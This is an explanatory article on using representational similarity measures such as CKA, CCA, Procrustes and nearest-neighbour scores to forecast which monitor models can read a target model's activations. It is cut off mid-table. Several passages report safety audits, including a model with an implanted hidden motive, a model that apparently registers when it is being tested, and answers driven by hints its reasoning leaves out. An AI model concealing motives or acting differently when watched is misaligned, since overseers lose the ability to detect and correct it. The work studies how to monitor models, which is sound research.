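# Predicting which monitor models can read which target models from representational similarity

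## What does it mean for one model to read another, and what would a forecast of it be?

A large language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, by running a long series of numerical computations on the text it is given. The intermediate results, called activations, can hold information that the model's written answer leaves out, and several groups have trained other models to turn them into plain statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool, which the company used in safety audits of its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them.

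A monitor model inspects a target model. The monitor often starts as a copy of the target, which is called same-model reading. In cross-model reading, the monitor is a different model, and choosing one by trial and error takes a lot of resources. Representational similarity, or how alike two models' activations are on the same inputs, might guide the choice in advance.

### From a sentence to activations

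In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the fragment "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found internal components that respond to Texas. When they suppressed these and switched on the corresponding components for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the intermediate step was present inside the model and had a causal effect on the answer. They also found a shortcut running alongside the two-step route, and they say their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers broader evidence. It found that unstated intermediate entities generally remain decodable at the last token of such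 questions, although they do not always become decodable in the order that step-by-step reasoning would suggest.

The mechanics are easier to follow in an open model of known size, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The model first looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer then takes that vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens; the other part, the MLP, processes each token's vector by itself. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update in one line. With h for the vector, ℓ for the layer and t for the token, it is

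h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + Attn(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t).

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers unless another layer removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into scores for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. If each of the eight words in the Dallas fragment is one token, Llama-3.1-8B produces 8 × 32 = 256 activations for it, which contain slightly more than a million numbers.

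### Why two models' activations do not line up

The first obstacle to comparing two models by their activations on the same sentence is that the models may differ in size. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so its activation vectors have twice as many entries as those of the 8B model, and it isn't clear which of its layers corresponds to layer 16 of the smaller model.

Equal width does not solve the problem, because the axes are arbitrary. Every layer reads from the residual stream through one matrix and writes back through another. If we rotate the whole stream by a matrix R and adjust all of those matrices to match, the model behaves the same, because (W Rᵀ)(R h) = W h. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn takes the activation (3, 4) to (−4, 3). The dot product of these activations is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, the same as for two unrelated directions, even though the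 original and rotated models give identical answers.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested a random rotation on a 200-million-parameter model, after replacing a normalization step that depends slightly on the axes. The rotation barely changed the model's prediction error. They also found that training leaves some axes special. In a typical layer of their ordinary model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They mainly suspected the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. These outliers help little in matching one model to another. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that earlier work had described the special axes as statistical anomalies without tying them to any function.

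A model family is one developer's series, usually with a common tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and much common training data. A lineage is a narrower group, made up of a base model and the models that someone trained further from its weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct belongs to the lineage of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-70B belongs to the same family but has weights of its own, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is outside both. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports plain dot-product similarity to Llama-3.1-8B of 85% for its Instruct version and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B, which has the same width. The older Llama-3-8B scored 97%, which would be very hard to explain if the two had started from separate random weights. A raw dot product therefore detects common descent well, but it does not show whether two unrelated models encode the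 same things along different axes. Indices such as CKA (centered kernel alignment) are designed to address that limitation.

### Three ways to read a target

The simplest reader is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and returns the probability of one property, for instance that the statement just processed is false. A linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, it has only 4,097 parameters to fit, 4,096 weights in w and the bias b. Running a probe takes almost no compute, but each new property needs a new probe and new labelled examples. The weights are also specific to the axes of the model that supplied the training activations, so using a probe on another model normally requires translating between the two models' axes.

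An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe activations, or answer questions about them, in words. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the user writes a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, and the software adds the target's activations to the verbalizer's residual stream at the placeholders. If the two models differ in width, an adapter has to convert the activations first. One target in the paper had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Asked for the word, the verbalizer was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Besides taking computing time, a verbalizer may attribute its own inferences to the target. In a post on the same work, Anthropic gives the example of a target that has registered several facts about a user but has not combined them to conclude that the user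 is Irish. A capable verbalizer might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target's.

The remaining option is to read what the target writes, including any chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). This needs no adapter or access to the weights, and any language model can attempt it. It fails when the text omits what drove the answer. Li and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B, before any training on the task, whether its answer would change without the hint. It predicted a change 8.6% of the time, on data balanced so that the answer changed in about half the cases. Anthropic found a similar gap with its verbalizer, which showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and on under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these readings directly, because a model's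 beliefs are not observable. The contrast between tests and ordinary use is better evidence that the tool detects something real.

### Reading and overseeing

Reading a target means recovering what its activations or text encode, while overseeing it means catching what is wrong. The grading scheme in one of Karvonen and colleagues' experiments separates the two. The targets had been fine-tuned on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and an auditing agent had to work out what that training was about. On the five-point scale, an audit that named the topic earned 2, and higher marks went to audits that also noticed something unsafe. With the verbalizer's help, the agent averaged 2. It succeeded at reading, but its audits would have been of limited use to someone deciding whether to release the model. This is not quite a failure of oversight, because five of the six targets behaved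 almost normally outside their narrow topic and there may have been little more to find.

An auditing game in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) shows this division of labour more clearly. The game used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted hidden motive. The verbalizer supplied descriptions, and a separate agent drew inferences from them. The agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the verbalizer and in under 3% with other tools. Better reading helped, but the agent still missed the motive most of the time. A forecast of how well one model reads another therefore covers, at best, one part of oversight.

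### The forecasting problem

Let E be a monitor (E for "explainer", the term Li and colleagues use) and M a target. The score s(E, M) compares the two models' activations on the same texts, which takes little compute and no labels. The dot-product version averages ⟨h_E, h_M⟩ over texts, layers and tokens. The outcome r(E, M) is the measured quality of E's reading of M, and obtaining it requires building and testing the reader. The forecasting problem is whether s ranks pairs in the same order as r.

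Kendall's tau is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs they order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if a target has 19 candidate monitors, there are 171 pairs, and if s and r agree on 150 of them, tau is (150 − 21)/171, or about 0.75. A tau of zero would mean that s is no better than chance. To be useful, a score also has to beat rules of thumb that need no computation, such as choosing a model from the target's own lineage or the largest one available.

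The outcome r is hard to define. For a probe, it can be accuracy on new examples. For a verbalizer, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) uses three judges, which assess whether an explanation lets a reader answer questions about the activation, whether the source text supports its claims, and how well it is written. An explanation can do well on one and badly on another, so a score might forecast one version of r but not the others. Measurement error also prevents any score from agreeing perfectly with r. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 descriptions that an automatic judge had marked zero. They attributed only about 27% to plain mistakes by the explainer, and many of the others to poor reference labels.

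The dot product gives the same value for (E, M) as for (M, E), as do many other indices, but E may read M better than M reads E. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the explainer had to predict how the target's output would change after an experimenter overwrote part of its activations. Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's output exactly in 54.1% of cases, while Qwen predicted Llama's in 41.7%. Most of that gap reflects the difficulty of the target, since each model reached about 85% of the score of the target's own copy. On the task with the hints, Llama reached 70% of the score of Qwen's own copy and Qwen reached 89% of the score of Llama's, an asymmetry that a symmetric s cannot explain by itself.

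### What a forecast would save

Twenty candidate models form 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of monitor and target. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, to train a verbalizer for Qwen3-8B, and about 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. At the lower figure, training all 380 pairs would take 3,800 processor-hours, not including testing. Measuring similarity takes far less computation because each model processes the texts only once, and the rest is arithmetic on stored numbers. Adding a twenty-first model would create 40 more ordered pairs but require only one more pass over the texts.

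Some designs reduce the compute needed for each new target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) keeps one shared monitor and trains only an adapter for each new target, and Karvonen and colleagues' verbalizers worked on further-trained versions of their targets without retraining. Probes need even less compute. A forecast saves the most compute when every pair needs its own large model.

A developer choosing a monitor for a fixed target needs only the top of the candidates' ranking. A score that separates Llama models from Qwen models but cannot rank the Llama models against each other would have a respectable tau but be little help in choosing among closely related models.

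Finding the targets that a fixed monitor cannot read is harder, because it requires a cut-off, which can only be set using at least some pairs with a measured r. Finding them matters because a verbalizer gives no warning when it fails. Karvonen and colleagues note that theirs often answers even when its confidence is low. A poor r can also mean that there was little to recover, which similarity between monitor and target does not measure. In one of their tests, the verbalizers for open models recovered only about 14% of the biographical facts that further training had put into the targets. But the targets themselves, which answered open questions about those facts with over 80% accuracy, fell to about 55% on yes-or-no versions, close to guessing.

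A forecast could also be used to choose which of the target's layers to read, in which case s and r each take the layer as a further argument. The choice matters more for some tasks than for others. Karvonen and colleagues' verbalizers classified text about equally well from activations a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the target, but did much worse at 10% depth or less. On the secret-keeping tests, they did better at the halfway point than at the three-quarter point. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the earliest layers hold less of the relevant information, besides having activations unlike any the verbalizers were trained on. If so, a similarity score that peaked in those layers would direct the monitor to where the target holds the least relevant information.

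## How is the similarity of two models' activations measured, and what does each measure miss?

A similarity measure counts some differences between two sets of activations and ignores others. A monitor may fail because of a difference that the measure ignored, so a score is useful only if the reader knows which differences the measure counts.

For all the measures below, a researcher first runs the same n texts through both models and keeps one vector per text from a chosen layer of each, usually the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. Matching the models token by token is difficult when their tokenizers split the text differently. The first model's vectors become the rows of a table X and the second model's become the rows of a table Y, with row i of both tables coming from text i. Each column holds one entry of the activation vectors. For most measures, the researcher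 then centres each column by subtracting its average.

### The measures and what they ignore

The **raw dot product** multiplies row i of X by row i of Y and averages over the texts. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives a cosine, which runs from −1 to 1. Both measures need models of equal width and, as explained earlier, depend on the models' arbitrary axes. Suppose four texts have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one model and (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in another. The second set is the first after a quarter turn, yet all four dot products are 0.

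Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed **CKA**, which avoids the problem by comparing texts with texts. In its linear form, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The numerator also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two n × n tables of dot products between texts. CKA is therefore high when pairs of texts with a large dot product in one model also have a large one in the other. It ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and the models can differ in width. In the quarter-turn example, XᵀX and YᵀY each have 2, 2 on the diagonal and XᵀY has the entries 0, 2, −2, 0. CKA is 8 / (√8 · √8) = 1.

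**Canonical correlation analysis** (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the texts, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the mean of these correlations, (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ)/m. Any invertible linear map leaves the score unchanged, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold. CCA therefore needs a lot of texts. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this invariance gives the same result for all activations whose width is at least the number of texts. On 1,000 texts, weighted sums of the 4,096 columns of Llama-3.1-8B can reproduce any pattern, so CCA would return 1 even if Y held random numbers. SVCCA reduces the problem by first dropping low-variance directions, with a usual cut-off of 1% of the variance according to *ReSi*, a benchmark of similarity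 measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024).

**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** rotates or reflects one set of points onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(XᵀY)).

Q ranges over rotations and reflections, and nuc is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance d ignores overall scale only if the researcher first rescales both tables to the same norm. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, convert d into a similarity using 1 − d/‖Y‖.

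The **mutual nearest-neighbour score** uses only the order of distances. For each text i, let N_X(i) be the k texts closest to it in the first model and N_Y(i) the k closest in the second. The score is the average of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k, the fraction of neighbours that appear in both lists. Any change to the activations that keeps the lists the same, even a nonlinear one, has no effect on the score.

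These measures are symmetric apart from how some are normalized, whereas linear regression generally gives a different result when the models are swapped. It fits a linear map B that predicts X from Y and reports the share of variance explained, R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖². It is the natural measure for a monitor that will use a linear translation, because B is such a translation.

### What a high CKA can hide

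Now suppose the first model has the columns 10·(1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 0, 0), and the second model has the same first column but (0, 0, 1, −1) as its second. The large column might separate English from French, and the small one might separate true statements from false ones. The first model then distinguishes true from false only in English, and the second only in French. The second model gives texts 1 and 2 the same activation, (10, 0), so no probe of any kind could tell them apart in that model.

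CKA can be close to 1 when two models' activations share one large column but are otherwise unrelated. Suppose the activation matrices X and Y share a column with squared length 400, and each has a second column with squared length 2 that is orthogonal to all the others. XᵀX and YᵀY then both have 400 and 2 on their diagonals, and the only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 400. The CKA score is 160,000 / 160,004, or about 0.99998. Without the shared column, it is 0.

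| Measure | Changes it ignores | Quarter turn | Hidden difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | Positive rescaling of single vectors | 0 | 0.995 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.99998 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 1% cut-off | As CCA, if the same directions survive the cut | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes, 1 − d/‖Y‖ | Rotation, reflection | 1 | 0.90 |
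| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that preserves neighbour lists | 1 (k = 2) | 1 (k = 1) |
| Regression R² | Any invertible map of Y; rotation and uniform scaling of X | 1 | 0.995 |

CCA shows the difference between the two models most clearly because it weights the large and small columns equally. SVCCA deletes the small column, which holds only 0.5% of the variance, and so gives a perfect match. The neighbour score also misses the difference, because text 1 is still closest to text 2 in both models, however small the gap between them.

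The general formula shows why CKA does so badly here. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal component (the principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them), μⱼ the same for Y, and cᵢⱼ the correlation across texts between the two. Then

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

CKA weights each match between a direction in one model and a direction in the other by the product of their variances. A direction with 0.5% of the variance in both models therefore affects the score by about 0.0025%. If the property a monitor needs lies in such a direction, CKA is close to useless for telling whether the two models share it.

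Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose to have CKA give more weight to large principal components. Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to share these components, and distances between inputs depend mainly on them. A measure that ignored scale would give the same score to networks that share only their large components as to networks that share only their small ones. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, CKA matched the corresponding layers of separately trained networks where CCA could not. This is good evidence that CKA detects broad similarity in organization, but a monitor usually has to find something more specific. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare models trained from different seeds, notes that such a global statistic does not identify which features the models share.

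CKA can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that in many cases they could easily change CKA by modifying activations while preserving what the network does. In the example above, adding one large column that no later layer uses would raise the score from 0 to 0.99998. A few inputs can also dominate the score, just as a few directions can. Nguyen and Raghu (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that small groups of images with similar simple statistics determined the geometry of many layers in large vision networks, and that these groups could differ between training runs.

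### From a grid of layers to one number

Comparing a 32-layer model with an 80-layer model gives a grid of 2,560 CKA scores, one for each pair of layers. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) computed such grids for 23 open-weight models and reduced each grid to a single score in two ways. The global average is the mean of the whole grid. The best-match average takes each layer's highest score with any layer of the other model, averages these within each model, and then averages the two results.

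The global average partly measures how much a model's layers resemble one another. If a two-layer model's layers have a CKA of 0.6 with each other, comparing the model with itself gives a grid of 1, 0.6, 0.6, 1, so the global average is 0.8 and the best-match average is 1. Potter and colleagues report a global average of 0.92 and a best-match average of 1 for Microsoft's phi-4 compared with itself. The global average can also rank a different model above the target's own copy. For example, a target whose two layers have a CKA of 0 with each other scores 0.5 against itself, but a model whose layers both blend the target's two normalized dot-product tables in equal parts would score 0.71.

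Among the 276 pairs that Potter and colleagues compared, the 4B and 12B versions of Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest score by either method, at 0.106 by the global average and 0.288 by the best match. Pairs from the same family generally scored higher than other pairs, so a developer who chose a monitor for Gemma-3-12B by family would favor the 4B version, while one who chose by score would avoid it. Scores also depend on the texts used. Agreement between scores on encyclopedia text and scores on school mathematics problems was lower than for most of the other variants tested. A developer who wants a monitor for deception would do better to measure similarity on texts that involve deception.

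Researchers can also compare layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 16 of 32 with layer 40 of 80, or take the highest similarity across all pairs of layers. The highest score can help researchers choose which layer to read, but it rises with the number of pairs searched, even when the models have nothing in common.

### What unrelated activations score

A null baseline is the score that a measure gives when the two models' activations are unrelated. The usual way to obtain one is to shuffle the rows of Y, so that each text in one model lines up with a random text in the other. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA's baseline is above zero and grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width, because each text has a large dot product with itself in any model. With few texts and many dimensions, these diagonal entries dominate both tables of dot products and make them look alike.

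For independent random noise, CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the width of both models and n is the number of texts. At a width of 4,096, that is 0.80 with 1,000 texts and 0.09 with 40,000. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, so measuring it is safer than calculating it. An "unbiased" version of CKA leaves out the diagonal of each similarity matrix and averages close to zero for unrelated data. The neighbour score has a baseline of k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 texts. If candidate monitors differ in size, raw CKA can therefore favour wider ones even when their activations are no more similar to the target's, while the neighbour score does not have this bias.

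Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling many times (200 in their experiments) and finding the value τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw CKA of 0.85 with τ at 0.80 becomes 0.25. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply each shuffle to all layers at once and recompute the maximum, so that τ accounts for choosing the highest score. When they replaced activations with pure noise and increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, the raw maximum rose but the calibrated maximum stayed flat. They developed the method to re-examine claims that separately trained models converge, but ranking monitors requires it too.

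Calibration does not reveal the hidden difference in the second example. The large shared column really does match between the two models, so with more texts of the same kind the score would pass any shuffling test.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) tested whether training can raise CKA even when the correspondence between sentences and brain scans is destroyed. Rahbar fine-tuned small Pythia language models on 627 sentences for which scans were available, training them to increase the CKA between their activations and the scans alongside the usual objective. In the smallest model, CKA rose from 0.10 to 0.34. It still reached 0.31 when the scans were shuffled across sentences or replaced with random noise. Across three model sizes, training with shuffled scans or noise produced 83% to 92% of the score obtained with the real scans. The real scans gave a reliably higher score,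 but only by 0.03 to 0.07.

A likely explanation is that each training step compared 16 sentences with a 128-dimensional target. Almost any such target places 16 sentences roughly equally far apart, so a model can raise its CKA by spreading out its representations of the sentences, without learning anything about the brain. The higher CKA also brought no detectable benefit on a grammar test, where the smallest model scored 74.5% with the brain objective and 74.1% without it.

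Rahbar also compared targets directly, without a model. A shuffled copy of the scans had a CKA of 0.204 with the original. The value equals the rank divided by the number of sentences (128/627), and the same relationship held at three other ranks. This baseline cannot simply be subtracted from a model's score, because the model scored only 0.095 before the extra training. The 83% to 92% share is specific to one brain dataset and one training objective, and there is no reason to expect the same share between two language models. The same check is easy to apply elsewhere, especially to an adapter or translation trained to make two models agree. Retraining it on shuffled pairs shows how much of the agreement remains.

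### Untrained models and the first token

Shuffling cannot show whether a similarity comes from training, because two networks with random weights may also give similar activations to texts that share words. Comparing untrained copies of the models shows how much of the score arises that way. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) made this comparison for Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, a Google model that reads text in both directions. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained pair and 0.81 to 0.82 for the untrained pair. Procrustes similarity was also lower for the trained pair, at 0.11 to 0.12 against 0.95. Only the neighbour score showed the expected pattern, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained pair and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained pair.

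Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the inversion to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. That fits the formula for CKA, which gives a score close to zero when one direction dominates each model and the two directions happen not to correlate, whatever else the models share. The untrained pair may score high simply because there are so few inputs. The study's word lists contain 24 pairs, or 48 inputs, and unrelated noise of these models' widths would score about 0.95 on that many. With one pair of models and very little data, the study is weak evidence that the neighbour score is better in general, but it shows that a raw CKA can be badly misleading.

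Very large activations are common at the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to a particular layer, where the first token's vector abruptly grows. From that layer on, the vector points in almost the same direction whatever the text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that the extreme values sit in a few coordinates, persist across layers and in effect act as fixed parameters of the model. Such a vector contains almost no information about the text, but it can dominate an average over tokens. When Cárdenas Piepereit averaged over all tokens, practically any two words, even random ones, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000.

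Centring removes the first token's contribution only if that contribution is the same for every text. When activations are averaged over tokens, it varies with text length, because the first token has a weight of 1/10 in a 10-token text and 1/20 in a 20-token text. If the texts vary in length, length can then be the largest source of variance, and two models will agree on it even if they share nothing else. Measured similarity can also be too low. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) describes a model whose input starts with the same special token for every text. If a researcher compares only that token's vectors at the first layer, centring turns these identical vectors into zeros, and the software reports a CKA of zero.

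Very large activations at the first position are a particular problem when choosing a monitor across model families, because the families differ in whether they have them. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), Llama and Mistral models start every sequence with a special beginning-of-sequence token, but Qwen and Pythia models do not. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found very large activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when that token was present. Gemma 3 still had them without the token, but they were much smaller. The same procedure can therefore put a huge constant into one model's activations and not into the other's. Leaving out the first position, as Cárdenas Piepereit did for the models that read left to right, is an easy precaution.

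### Do the measures track what models do?

Klabunde and colleagues built ReSi to find out by experiment which similarity measure to use. It applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs, in six tests where there is independent evidence about which models are alike.

Two of the tests use predictions. The researchers trained ten copies of a classifier that differed only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. They checked whether pairs with more similar activations also had more similar accuracy, or more similar outputs on individual inputs. They report the result as a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. Three further tests check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained differently: on correct or randomized labels, on data with or without shortcuts that give away the answer, and on text altered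 to different degrees. The last test checks whether a measure gives neighbouring layers of a model a higher similarity than distant ones.

The table gives results for BERT, an older text model, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The neighbour measure is Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to the mutual nearest-neighbour score. It divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. The rows for labels, shortcuts and altered text report how cleanly the measure separated the groups, with 1 as the best possible score.

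| Test | CKA | SVCCA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Randomized labels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Altered training text | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The measures do well at ordering layers, moderately well at tracking outputs, and no better than chance at tracking accuracy. The row on shortcuts is the most relevant to oversight because it tests whether two models rely on the same features. CKA's score of 0.38 is poor, given that the worst of the 24 measures scored 0.27. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend it or the related distance correlation for language models. CKA is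 a reasonable default there, but it is weak on some tests.

Scaling the activations to a common size lowered Procrustes distance's score for separating the models trained on randomized labels from 0.86 to 0.49. The ranking of the measures also changes with the model. On SmolLM2, a newer language model with 1.7 billion parameters, CKA's correlation with differences in outputs was 0.52 and Jaccard's was only 0.24, the reverse of their order on BERT.

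ReSi compares only the last hidden layer of each model. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) combines several layers. It converts each layer's table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from text to text, then multiplies the tables together, which reinforces the relations that the layers share. On BERT, combining layers raised CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy from −0.06 to 0.43 but made CKA worse for differences in outputs. On SmolLM2, the combined version of distance correlation reached 0.74 for differences in outputs, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary version. Layers spread across the whole network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for outputs. Someone forecasting how well a monitor will read a target would not know in advance whether combining layers would help or which layers to combine.

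ReSi's evidence also applies only indirectly to the forecasting problem. The models in its two prediction tests share an architecture and differ only in their seeds, whereas a developer choosing a monitor compares models of different sizes and families. The outcome in these tests is agreement between the models' predictions, which error-overlap measures can compute directly from the outputs. A monitor might classify film reviews differently from a target and still read the target's activations well.

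The number of pairs can make such evidence look stronger than it is. ReSi's 45 pairs come from ten models, and each model appears in nine pairs. In a separate experiment on 17 languages, Rahbar found a trend with p = 0.0006 when treating all 272 ordered pairs as independent, and p = 0.155 when treating the languages as the units. By the same reasoning, the 380 ordered pairs from 20 candidate models are closer to 20 independent observations than to 380.

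## Have independently trained models converged on the same representations?

If all capable models organized text in the same way, up to a rotation, almost any of them could monitor any other, and similarity scores would be of little use for choosing between them. If models resemble each other only where their developers made the same choices, the choice of monitor matters a great deal. Researchers have debated which is closer to the truth since 2024, mostly by comparing language models with vision models.

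### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different objectives, training data and even modalities, such as text and images, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph of a red ball and the caption "a red ball" are shadows of the same scene, so a vision model and a language model that both infer enough about the scene should end up with similar representations.

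The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses the mutual nearest-neighbour score. The paper grouped 78 vision models by performance on a standard set of tasks and found that models in the more capable groups resembled one another more. To compare vision with language, it gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then used the score to count how often neighbouring images had neighbouring captions. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. Language models with a closer match also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics, but this is weak evidence that a more accurate picture of reality explains the match, because larger models tend to do better on most tests anyway.

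Huh and colleagues suggest several causes. Each additional task rules out some representations, so models that have to do many tasks have fewer to choose from. Capacity may matter too, because a large model is more likely than a small one to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. They also have a mathematical argument about an idealized model that learns which items occur together. After training, the dot product of the vectors for items x and y is

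log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] + constant,

where P(x, y) is the probability that the two occur together. The logarithm is 0 for items that co-occur as often as chance and about 1.39 for items that co-occur four times as often. Two such models whose data had the same co-occurrences would have the same dot products up to a constant, and a CKA of 1.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this argument explains real models. Co-occurrence may differ between text and images, and vectors with a few thousand entries may not be able to reproduce a table covering billions of items. It is also unclear how the argument applies to language models, which have a different training objective.

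Even complete convergence would not show that the models represent the world correctly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a horse in poor light sets off the same internal state as a dog. Correlation alone cannot settle whether that state stands only for dogs or also for badly lit horses. Similarity scores have the same limitation because they compare how two models arrange inputs, not what their internal states stand for. If a monitor and its target both confuse horses with dogs, their similarity scores may be high, but the monitor will miss the target's mistake.

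### Does the trend survive calibration?

Larger language models are usually wider and deeper, which inflates the highest raw CKA over all pairs of layers. Their similarity to vision models could therefore appear to grow even if nothing had converged. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 204 language-vision model pairs, using 1,024 of the Wikipedia images and captions. They applied their shuffling calibration to the highest score over layers. Only about 5% of shuffled maxima exceed the calibration's threshold. Scores at or below it become 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

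Calibration reduced the correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which is weaker than the Platonic one because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

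Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself can remove the trend. They show that the average CKA over all shuffles of m items is

√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (m − 1), with PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along a layer's principal components. PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the activations effectively use. It is 100 if 100 directions have equal variance, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. Two layers with a PR of 100 would score about 0.10 by chance on 1,024 items.

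The threshold for a maximum over layers closely follows the highest of these chance levels, which comes from the layers that use the most directions. Those layers need not have the highest real score. Suppose a small language model has a maximum of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.45 and 0.25. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.33 to 0.27. With the neighbour score, the chance level is the same for every pair of layers, so only random variation in the shuffles could cause such a reversal.

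Shi and colleagues checked four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Raw maximum over layers | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
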